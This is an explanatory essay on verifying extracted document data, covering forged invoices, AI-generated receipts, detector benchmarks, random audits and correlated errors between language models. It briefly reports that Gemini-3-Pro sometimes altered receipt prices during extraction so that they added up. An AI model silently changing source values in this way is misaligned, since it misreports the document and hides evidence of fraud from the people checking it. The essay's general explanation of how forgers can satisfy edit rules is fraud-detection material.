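Going back to the page settles what a document says, but that is no help if someone made the document up. A fabricated invoice is a source error made on purpose, and the argument that edit rules won't find it is short:

1. An edit rule compares the values in a record with each other or with fixed bounds.
2. A forger chooses those values.
3. The forger knows the rules or can guess them.
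4. So a careful forgery passes every rule, and a model that extracts it perfectly copies the lie into the database.

On the sample invoice, 13 fields have to satisfy six equations. A forger can choose any three quantities, three prices and a tax rate, then calculate the other six numbers from them. The resulting invoice passes even if the supplier doesn't exist. Sum checks work much better against misreadings, because a misreading passes only if its errors happen to satisfy Ae = 0. They also miss a change to the bank account on a genuine invoice, because the amounts still agree.

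The rules are easy to guess because Peppol publishes its formulas, governments publish their tax rates, and most people know that an invoice should add up. Better extraction doesn't help catch a fabricated invoice, because the record already matches the page. It may even make review less likely, since a misread digit could break a rule and send the invoice to a reviewer.

The argument assumes a careful forger who has to satisfy only the rules that check a single record. But many forgers are careless, some rules are secret, and a company can compare a document with others the forger has never seen.

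### Receipts that don't add up

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models and people could tell generated receipts from real ones. They generated 935 receipt images with OpenAI's models and added 300 photographs of real receipts. Five language models checked each image's appearance, arithmetic and facts such as the shop's address, then judged whether it was generated. Thirty people each rated about 100 images on appearance alone, typically taking 14 seconds per image. A rating of 3 or lower out of 5 counted as "generated".

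| Judge | Generated receipts caught | Real receipts wrongly flagged | Generated receipts with a wrong sum, according to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | Not asked |

People were better than any model at seeing that the fakes looked wrong. They gave the generated receipts an average realism score of 2.60 and the real ones 4.47, a wider gap than any model's. But few people can add up ten prices in 14 seconds, and the two best models reported wrong sums more often than any other fault.

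The last column contains the models' own reports, which nobody verified by adding up the receipts. Grok 4's reports are weak evidence because it also labeled nearly every real receipt as generated. The reports from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more believable because those models flagged few real receipts. The sums are also probably wrong because the image generator drew the digits without calculating anything.

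A fixed rule can find a wrong sum with less computation than a model needs, provided that the extraction model copied the figures unchanged. Gemini-3-Pro sometimes changed prices on receipts so that they added up. If a model does this to a forged receipt, it removes the best evidence of the forgery.

Using one of these models as a detector would still mean checking many real receipts. Suppose 50 of a company's 10,000 expense receipts are generated. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 would catch about 49 of them and flag about 700 real ones, so only 6.5% of the receipts it flagged would be generated. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about 40 and flag about 230 real ones, which raises that share to 15%.

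Zhang, Ren and colleagues simulated forgers who got their sums right by discarding every verdict that rested on arithmetic alone. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.918, and GPT-5 Nano's from 0.685 to 0.518. The better models had other evidence, such as a shop address in "Anytown, USA". But the receipts still contained any wrong sums they started with, and noticing one may have made a model more likely to doubt the address as well.

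Real cases also suggest that forgers are careless, but they are a biased sample because reviewers and software find the careless forgeries first. *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, quotes the institute's head of data analytics as saying he has yet to see a generated receipt that would fool him, but he wouldn't know about any that had. The article also repeats a figure from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, that generated receipts made up about 14% of fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025 and none in 2024.

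A careful forger doesn't need an image generator. According to *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), underground sellers of fake identity documents seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing.

### Newer image generators

Zhang, Ren and colleagues expect wrong sums to become a weaker sign of fabrication as generators improve. Later work supports them on the appearance of fabricated documents but provides little evidence about the arithmetic.

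In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI image tools to alter one field in each of 4,061 real receipts and forms. They tested three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine documents. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a forged document higher than a genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports on a follow-up with more than 3,000 forgeries made with GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI generator.

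| Detector | Older kinds of forgery | AIForge-Doc | GPT-Image-2 forgeries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruFor, for images in general | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper, for documents | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, asked for its opinion | – | 0.509 | – |

People who tried to spot the GPT-Image-2 forgeries were right 50.1% of the time, and GPT-Image-2 itself accepted nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine. Only months earlier, Wu and colleagues had rejected the output of its predecessor, GPT-Image-1, because the altered text was blurry and didn't match its surroundings.

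A sum check would probably have caught many of the altered totals in AIForge-Doc, because the researchers changed amounts at random and left the other numbers alone. But amounts were the usual target in only one of the four source collections, which supplied 1,000 of the images. In 1,388 others, about a third of the set, the altered field was a phone number or part of a shop's address, which a sum check doesn't test.

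Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, found similar weaknesses with a larger set called AIGDoc. It has 27,000 generated images of documents from 13 generation methods, with equal numbers of real ones, so guessing gets 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. On documents from GPT-Image-2, eight of the nine scored between 47.0% and 51.3%, and the other scored 74.2%. A detector the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3% overall and 83.9% on GPT-Image-2, but only 50.0% on digital documents altered by Google's Nano-Banana-2. *A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026) similarly reports that, across 8,602 images including receipts, detectors that did well on one kind of image often failed on another.

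AIForge-Doc and AIGDoc test how documents look. Neither measures how often the sums add up, so the 97.2% from the receipts has no direct equivalent for newer generators. Incorrect sums probably won't remain a sign of fabrication. Once a generator accurately copies the text it receives, the sums on the receipt will be correct if the sums in the text are, and a forger can calculate those in a spreadsheet.

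As visual signs of forgery weaken, researchers are turning to checks for consistency. A fully synthetic identity card has no genuine hologram or paper to inspect, so *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, recommends checking its structure, its fit with the official template and the agreement between its fields. But a forger who knows the rules can make the fields agree.

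### Real balances under another name

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested reviewers on documents whose amounts were all genuine. They used AI agents to make 134 forged files from 47 real bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents, replacing the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. Every amount, date and balance stayed the same, so the changes could not cause any file to fail a balance rule.

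Three freelancers who had worked as loan processors or underwriters (people who judge whether a lender should accept an applicant) each reviewed one applicant's documents without knowing that anyone had altered the files. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". In another 14 (10.6%), they gave a reason that pointed to a real alteration.

All 14 came from mismatched identifying numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement, and none from the look of an altered field. In seven of the 14, the reviewer also thought that a savings statement looked edited, but the genuine statement had the same shading and layout. The other three suspicions were about details that were also true of the originals, including an account that really was empty.

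The numbers disagreed because the editing process had made mistakes, which the researchers knew about and left in:

| Mismatch in the identifying numbers | Files reviewed | Reviewer found evidence of the forgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Of the 132 files, 101 contradicted themselves or another file, and the reviewers reported the contradiction for 14 of them. A program that compared account and taxpayer numbers across a whole application would probably have found far more. It would also flag honest applicants who have two accounts or whose forms hide part of a number, and Ren and colleagues didn't measure how often that would happen. They also didn't test a set of documents with no contradictions. The 31 files without one were mostly credit-card statements, so the type of document may partly explain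 the zero.

The 10.6% comes from only three people and isn't an estimate for the profession. Each saw a different set of documents, for a flat fee of $25 or $30. The advertised time of one to three hours allowed about one and a half to four minutes per file. Every file was forged, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have suspected a genuine one. A lender would normally have other checks as well.

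*GPT4o-Receipt*, *AIForge-Doc* and the loan study all have authors at Scam.ai, which develops products for detecting document fraud. The GPT-Image-2 follow-up comes from the same group. The company benefits if lenders believe that their own staff miss forgeries. The nine-detector test in AIGDoc, by a different team at Baidu and several Chinese universities, also found existing detectors weak, but the result for human reviewers has no such independent support.

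### What a rejection teaches

Some rules are hard for a forger to guess. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a private system for checking scanned passports, birth certificates and driving licences, which uses data from the criminal police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. One of the system's rules is that the issue date must be a working day in the issuing country, and a forger may not think of that country's public holidays.

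Someone who alters a genuine passport satisfies the issue-date rule without knowing it exists, because the altered passport keeps the original's valid issue date. The loan applicants' statements kept correct balances in the same way.

Rules also become less secret over time, because people can learn about them from rejections. In *License to Steal* (1996), Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police detective who teaches at Harvard, describes this happening in American health insurance. Insurers and public programmes such as Medicare pay most claims automatically, using software that checks, for example, that the patient has cover, that the treatment fits the diagnosis and that the price is within limits. These checks, which the industry calls edits, are meant for honest doctors who make mistakes, so when a claim fails, the system explains why and the doctor can correct it.

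A dishonest doctor gets the same explanation and can use it to find a version that passes, just as a model can in the retry loop whose error message contains the answer. Sparrow told a US Senate subcommittee in 2009 that criminals only have to learn to "bill your lies correctly".

He also argued that automatic rejection wastes evidence. When a claim arrives for treating a patient who had already died, the software refuses to pay and nobody follows up. But such a claim strongly suggests that the provider is inventing treatments, so someone should review the provider's claims that passed. Similarly, if a supplier's invoice fails because the bank account doesn't exist, a company could review the supplier's other invoices. It would be a mistake to just correct the account number and pay.

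Because new rules take time to write, forgers have time to learn the existing ones. Schmidberger and colleagues trained two small language models to write checks from descriptions in plain German or English. Without repairs to the code, no version produced exactly the right output in more than 30% of attempts, so experts still have to do most of the writing.

### Interviews that nobody gave

Some survey interviewers make up their data. Someone paid per interview can fill in the questionnaire at home without visiting anyone. The answers will usually pass the edit rules, because the interviewer knows the questionnaire well and the software may flag contradictions as the answers are entered. Some of these interviewers are caught because their interviews resemble one another.

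Schäfer, Schräpler and colleagues (2005) tested two ways of finding fabricated interviews in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey whose staff had already found and removed some. One method compared the first digits of the reported amounts with Benford's law, a pattern in many kinds of data in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. The other measured how much the answers varied from one interview to the next, since people who invent answers tend to avoid unusual ones. Both methods identified the fakers who had already been caught, but this doesn't show how often they would miss more skilful ones.

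An interviewer can also copy a real interview and change a few answers. In 2016 Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins searched for such near-duplicates in 1,008 national surveys. They compared each respondent with the one who gave the most identical answers, and treated the pair as suspicious if more than 85% of their answers matched. By their standard, about one survey in five probably contained a substantial amount of fabricated data.

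Researchers at Pew Research Center objected that honest surveys can produce high matches too, particularly if they have few answer options, many respondents or a population that mostly agrees. For example, if 90% of people give the same answer to each yes-or-no question, two honest respondents match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions on average. In a survey of 1,000 people, a respondent's closest match among the other 999 will often be above 85%.

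These tests therefore produce leads. To confirm one, survey offices go back to the household and ask whether anyone came.

### Comparing a document with the rest of the file

The same idea works on documents, because a forger controls one submission and usually can't see the others. Schmidberger and colleagues describe a system that checks whether a document's number appears only once in the database. Its most complicated rule tests whether the numbers of all documents of the same type rise with their issue dates.

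A rule might check that a supplier's invoice numbers increase with their dates. If the company already has the sample supplier's invoices 4410, dated 12 March, and 4530, dated 10 April, an invoice dated 3 April should have a number in between. A forger who has never seen one of this supplier's invoices will probably guess badly, but one who has seen a recent invoice can come close. Even a number in the right range may match a genuine invoice in the company's own files. The chance of this is about one in ten if the company receives a tenth of the supplier's invoices.

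Comparing records makes forgery harder but not impossible. How much harder depends on what the forger has seen, and an employee who handles the supplier's invoices has seen all of them.

Repeated submissions by one person are more revealing. ICAEW lists totals that repeatedly fall just below the company's expense limit as a warning sign. A single receipt for 48 under a limit of 50 looks normal, and no rule applied to that receipt alone could flag it. Suppose 5% of honest receipts fall between 45 and 50. An employee who submits 20 receipts would have one in that range on average, and only about one honest employee in 3,000 would have six or more by chance. A company with 3,000 employees should therefore expect to suspect one of them wrongly. Some people also honestly keep their spending just under the limit, so the company needs to ask before it accuses anyone.

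A company can also compare a file with genuine files from the same issuer. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for French sick-leave certificates, which patients often receive as PDFs from online doctors' services. Each service's software builds its files in a characteristic way, so the program learns that pattern from certificates known to be genuine and checks whether a new one follows it.

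In a test on synthetic certificates from two invented issuers, a program compared each certificate with its issuer's pattern. It flagged all 300 forgeries by people who didn't know the pattern, but none of the 60 by someone who did. It also flagged none of the 60 genuine certificates. Without the pattern, it gave every certificate, genuine or forged, the same score.

The 300 amount to ten distinct cases, because the program's rules gave the same result every time for a given issuer and type of forgery. As El Jakani and colleagues point out, the program detects departures from the pattern, "not semantic truth". A certificate that a doctor issues because a patient lied will still follow the pattern.

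### Asking the issuer

A forger controls the document but not the records of the bank that supposedly issued it. Ren and colleagues recommend that lenders who need to be sure get the information from the issuer or through another trusted channel. ChannelNews reports similar advice for businesses to check documents against the original transaction systems. For each of the 134 forged loan documents, the bank or employer could have said at once that it had no such customer or employee.

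The company has to choose the contact channel itself, because calling the phone number printed on a forged invoice may reach the forger. In 931 of the AIForge-Doc images, the altered field was a phone number, which could change who answers a call about the document. A company should use the number it has on file from earlier dealings, and it shouldn't accept a new number and a new bank account in the same message.

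Confirming an invoice by phone takes longer than a 45-second look at the page, so few companies can do it for every invoice. As with the influence score in selective editing, companies should prioritize calls by the amount of money at stake. They should also call about a supplier's first invoice or a changed bank account, even when the amounts are ordinary.

A company doesn't need to ask whether a document is genuine if it comes from the issuer's own system. Some companies are trying out digital receipts that go straight from the shop's system to theirs, so the employee never handles them. Networks such as Peppol carry invoices between the seller's and buyer's systems. A forger would have to impersonate another company on the network, which is usually harder than producing a convincing page.

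A digital signature protects a file that passes through other people's hands. The issuer's software computes a code from the file's contents and a secret key, and anyone can check the code with a matching key that the issuer publishes. If someone changes a digit of the signed contents, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can produce a new valid code. A forger who knows how the check works still can't pass it, whereas one who knows about a sum check can choose figures that add up.

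Checking digital signatures has practical weaknesses. Issuers don't sign most of the certificates in circulation, according to El Jakani and colleagues, and researchers have changed what a signed PDF displays while its signature still counted as valid. It is safer for the receiving software to read the values from the signed data, where the issuer provides it, and ignore the page image. The company also needs to know that the published key belongs to the issuer.

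A register shows only whether the supplier, doctor or account exists, and it helps only if someone consults it and keeps it current. In 2008 investigators for a US Senate subcommittee estimated that Medicare had paid up to 478,500 claims between 2000 and 2007 that carried the identification numbers of dead doctors. Each number had the right format and had once belonged to a real doctor, so a format check would not have flagged it.

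All of these methods assume that the issuer is honest. In the health-care frauds that Sparrow describes, the doctor who issues the claim is lying and will confirm it if asked. Sparrow criticised official audits that asked providers for medical records to support their claims, because a provider who invents a treatment can also invent the notes. Auditors need to ask the patient instead. Similarly, the supplier who billed for one unit too many can sign the invoice, appear in every register and confirm the amount by phone, and only the people who unpacked the delivery can say that a unit was missing.

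## Evidence from outside the record

A company can calculate its hit rate from its reviewers' notes, but not its miss rate, because reviewers check every flagged record and none of the records that passed. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, the rules flagged 60 and the reviewers found 15 errors among them. They would have found the same 15 whether the other 940 records contained no errors, five or 300. Running the rules again can't help, since those 940 records have already passed them. Someone has to compare passing records with something other than the rules, and the obvious place to start is the page the data came from.

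### Auditing the records that passed

In a random audit, the company draws a sample of passing records, and a person checks each one against its page and counts the mismatches. If a share p of the passing records is wrong, the chance that all n records in the sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 records and an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If an audit of 300 records finds no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n records with no errors, the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records. At 45 seconds each, 300 records take just under four hours and 3,000 take more than 37.

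An error rate below 1% among the records that pass can still mean a high miss rate. Suppose the company in the example has 100,000 records. The rules flag 6,000, and reviewers find that 1,500 of those are wrong. If an audit of 300 of the other 94,000 records finds no errors, about 940 of the 94,000 could still be wrong. In that case, the rules would have missed 940 of 2,440 errors, or 39%. The real number in the example is 500, and an audit of 300 would find none of them about one time in five.

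Finding a few errors doesn't give a precise miss rate either. Two errors in 300 suggest about 630 errors in all and a miss rate of 29%, but they are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 60%.

The sample also has to cover the kinds of invoices where errors cluster. A new supplier with 50 invoices will probably not appear among 300 drawn from 94,000, so the company should sample new layouts separately. Comparing the extracted data with the page finds only extraction errors. It misses overbilling, because the overbilled amount is also on the page.

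Jin and colleagues write that financial institutions already have to check samples of processed items, including those that software approved without review. Banks can also use the results to keep their confidence scores up to date.

### Correcting a total with a random sample

Selective editing, which sends only the highest-scoring records to reviewers, relies on past data to show that the errors left behind are harmless. In *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing*, Maiki Ilves and Thomas Laitila (2009) replace that assumption with a measurement. Staff raise the cut-off so that they review fewer high-scoring records, and spend the time they save on a random sample of the rest. For a company that has all its invoices, the corrected total is

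corrected total = recorded total − Σ eₖ / πₖ

The sum runs over the sampled invoices. For each one, eₖ is the recorded amount minus the true amount, and πₖ is the probability that the sample would include it. Dividing by πₖ makes each sampled invoice stand for the similar ones that nobody checked. (A survey office also divides by the probability that the firm was in the survey at all.)

No score would flag any of the 10,000 invoices that a model read 3.00 too high, and the recorded total is 30,000 too high. If staff check a random 500, each invoice's probability of selection, πₖ, is 0.05, and they find an error of 3.00 each time. The correction is 500 × 3.00 / 0.05 = 30,000, which exactly equals the error in the total.

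If the errors are instead 3.00 too high or too low at random, the total is typically off by only 300. The correction then makes it worse, typically off by about 1,300, because the 500 sampled errors won't cancel exactly and dividing by 0.05 multiplies the remainder by 20.

Ilves and Laitila found the same trade-off in a simulation. They generated 10,000 true values averaging five, replaced 40% of them with random numbers, and repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 to estimate the true total of 50,032. Both methods checked between 11% and 14% of each sample. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error.

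| Direction of the errors | Bias, selective editing alone | Typical error, selective editing alone | Typical error, with a random sample added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 2% | 1,406 | 2,858 |
| Mostly too low | −18% | 9,117 | 2,380 |
| Mostly too high | 24% | 12,035 | 3,801 |

The bias with the random sample was zero in every case. The simulation was unfavorable to selective editing, which works best when a few records make up much of the total, as they do for most companies' invoices. But an accounts department seldom knows in advance whether its errors are mostly in the same direction, and language models tend to repeat their mistakes.

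The method corrects the total but not the unchecked records. The company learns that it has overpaid by about 30,000, but it has fixed only the 500 invoices that staff checked.

### Planting known errors

Auditors have to read many correct records to find a few wrong ones. It takes less work to change some values in records known to be correct and count how many of the changes the rules catch. Panda's test on company accounts used this method, and a program caught 52.8% of the altered numbers. The method gives a true miss rate, but only for the kind of error that the tester thought of.

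Planted errors are often too easy to catch to be a good test. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, had two language models judge records that other models had extracted from American companies' annual reports. Both judges rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted a defect, but they disagreed on about 14% of 700 real records. Gun also copied passages about economic shocks into 18 report sections where four models had found none. One passage turned out to lack a necessary detail, and both judges found the other 17. Some of these didn't fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to notice than passages that belonged there.

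Errors from a random audit are a fairer model for planted errors than those in a company's log of reviewers' corrections. The log contains only errors in records that the rules flagged, so a test based on it would make the rules look better than they are.

### What a pass rate leaves unknown

*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) tested two tools on 102 invoices:

| Tool | Fields right | Consistency checks passed |
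| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaExtractor, which uses a language model | 94% | 93% |
| Docling, which analyses the page layout | 63% | 80% |

The two figures for LlamaExtractor measure different things, since one counts fields and the other counts checks. Neither shows how many of the wrong fields were in invoices that passed the checks.

A tool's overall accuracy and the number of records that fail a check don't determine how many errors are in the records that pass. Suppose a tool extracts 17 fields from each of 100 invoices and gets 94% of the values right, leaving 102 wrong. Each invoice has one check, and seven invoices fail it. Those seven have 119 fields between them, so they could contain all 102 wrong values, and every invoice that passed would be correct. But if each failing invoice contained only one wrong value, the 93 that passed would contain the other 95, an average of just over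 one each.

Both cases are consistent with 94% of fields being right and 93% of checks passing. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to report accuracy separately for the invoices that passed and those that failed, as Hemmer and colleagues did for receipts.

Docling's accuracy was 31 points lower than LlamaExtractor's, but its pass rate was only 13 points lower. A company that saw only Docling's 80% pass rate would not guess that more than a third of the fields were wrong.

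### How independent is the evidence?

Auditing every record by hand is too slow, so companies also look for evidence that software can collect. The value of this evidence depends on what it shares with the original extraction, because a mistake in anything they share can affect both.

| Evidence | What it shares with the extraction | A wrong value it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the value on the page | The page and the value itself | The subtotal, entered as the total |
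| The same model reads again | The page, the model and usually the instructions | Any misreading that the model repeats |
| Another model reads the page | The page, and often the instructions | A misreading that both models find plausible |
| A person reads the page | The page | A smudged or misprinted digit |
| Last year's record | Often the model, and the supplier's layout | The same mistake made in both years |
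| The company's own order and delivery note | Little, if its staff wrote them | A mistake by those staff |

Checking that each extracted value appears on the page catches invented values but not values taken from the wrong place. On a set of real invoices, Jin and colleagues found 85.4% of one model's values somewhere on the page, but only 51.7% were correct. On synthetic invoices, 98.4% of another model's values were on the page and 63.9% were correct. In both tests, at least a third of all the values were on the page but wrong. Some of these were probably near misses, because the scoring was strict and a company name had to match the answer key in every letter and digit.

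Checking where on the page the value appears is more useful. Jin and colleagues compared each value's position with the position of the same field on the most similar earlier documents, and the comparison was among the strongest signals of whether a value was right. This check helps little with a layout the company has never seen.

Some systems mark the place on the page where the model probably found the value, so that a reviewer can check it quickly. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. It marked the right place for 85.2% of fields on documents like those it was trained on, but for only 58.6% and 69.9% on two unfamiliar kinds of form. The value can be right when the marked place is wrong, or the reverse, so the paper scores them separately.

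A search can also reject correct values. In another study of annual reports, described in the part after next, four models correctly extracted the same sentence, which ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number and header in the middle, so the software found no match and discarded all four.

### Second readings

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second reading, but that reading is also the least independent. Jin and colleagues asked each model five times and used the share of matching answers to predict whether a value was right. The AUC, also used in the forgery tests, was between 0.54 and 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Overall, this method did no better than the confidence the model stated after one reading.

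Changing the question helps more. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o read invoices with two prompts. One asked for the value of each field, which can lead a model to invent a value for a blank field. The other asked the model to list the values it could see, which makes it more likely to overlook something. When the two readings disagreed, the value was less likely to be right. Adding the second reading to a score that already combined many other signals raised its AUC from 0.911 to 0.928, but the test had only 267 fields, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Five readings with the same prompt reached an AUC of 0.744 on their own. Signals from separate text-recognition software reached 0.896, slightly more than the 0.880 from the model's own probabilities.

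Different models make many of the same mistakes, so using a different model as a check adds less independence than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

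In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two readers are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

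p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each get 3.4% of values wrong, as the best system did in Zhang and colleagues' test on short documents. Out of 10,000 values, each model gets 340 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 12 values. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong on about 97.

The 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families, using classifiers that labeled claims as true or false from the models' internal activity. For models from the same family, the average was 0.36. Choosing a model from a different family lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

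These tests used multiple-choice questions and true-or-false claims, but extracted values can be wrong in many more ways, so two wrong readings will sometimes differ and reveal the error. Agreement between models is also useful evidence, though not proof. In *FORUM* (2026), where models had to locate things in images, answers were right 31% of the time when one model gave them, 60% when two agreed and 85% when three did. On Jin and colleagues' real invoices, adding a second model raised the share of fields that software could approve from about 40% to 49%, with at most 10% of the approved fields wrong.

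People are probably a better check on models than other models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Gun reports a small comparison in which two models and two people judged whether 100 altered quotations had kept their meaning. The models agreed on 86 and the people on 83, but on six of the 86 where the models agreed, both people had chosen a different answer.

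The result of a second reading also depends on how a company asks for it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten publications and a finished table of data from them, and asked it to check the table. The model found two of the 39 errors they had planted. It missed every case in which they had swapped the contents of two rows or columns, and it cited page numbers to confirm the misplaced entries. The test was small and dates from autumn 2024, and the model had to check five documents at once, so current models would probably do better.

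The result still favours a different arrangement, in which the second reader extracts the values from the page without seeing the first answer and a program compares the two sets of values. A reader who starts with a plausible answer can accept it without checking the page.

### Four models that missed the same clauses

Models can also share a mistake because they get their input from the same pipeline. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, tested this on 15,600 annual reports of American companies. Four open models looked for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. They read the same passages, selected by keyword rules, and followed the same instructions. They agreed on about 89% of the reports, so a company that reviewed only disagreements would have accepted those answers unchecked.

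To check the agreed answers, Gun drew 220 reports in which all four models had recorded no limit and had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read them in full. They found a limit in 16. All 16 misses came from steps that the four models shared:

| Why all four models recorded nothing | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| The instructions didn't ask for that kind of clause as a limit | 8 |
| The keyword rules hadn't selected the passage | 5 |
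| The limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| The sentence ran across a page break, and the software discarded the quotations | 1 |

The sample deliberately included many reports with loan contracts attached, where misses were more common. After adjusting for this, Gun estimates that about 5% of the reports with four matching blanks contained a limit, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. Under a narrower definition of a limit, the figure is about 1%. The stronger models could also have missed some of the same limits, in which case both figures are too low.

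Comparing the models with each other could not have revealed these errors. For a numerical field, each model's answer is the sum of the true value, an error shared by all the models, and an error of its own. Subtracting one answer from another cancels the true value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors.

Gun showed this by changing one shared rule to also count limits in the attached contracts. The share of reports with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Counting the contracts also reduced the measured increase in that share between the early 2000s and the early 2020s, from about 13 points to less than 8.

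A second model is therefore more useful if it gets the whole document and separately written instructions. The random audit should also include records on which all the models agree.

### Records that someone else made

Last year's record provides a check that doesn't depend on this year's page, but the same model may have read both and made similar errors. An official register avoids that problem because other people compiled it. The official county returns were therefore a real test of Zhou and Snyder's election totals, and the public spending database could show that the $34 million contract values were wrong. Registers cover few fields, though. A business register can confirm a supplier's name and tax number, but not the price of an item on an invoice.

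The best outside evidence for amounts is usually in the company's own files. *Invoice Information Extraction* describes three-way matching, in which the company compares each invoice with its purchase order and the note staff write when the goods arrive. For the sample invoice, the delivery note would show that one unit of the second item never arrived, which the invoice alone could not show.
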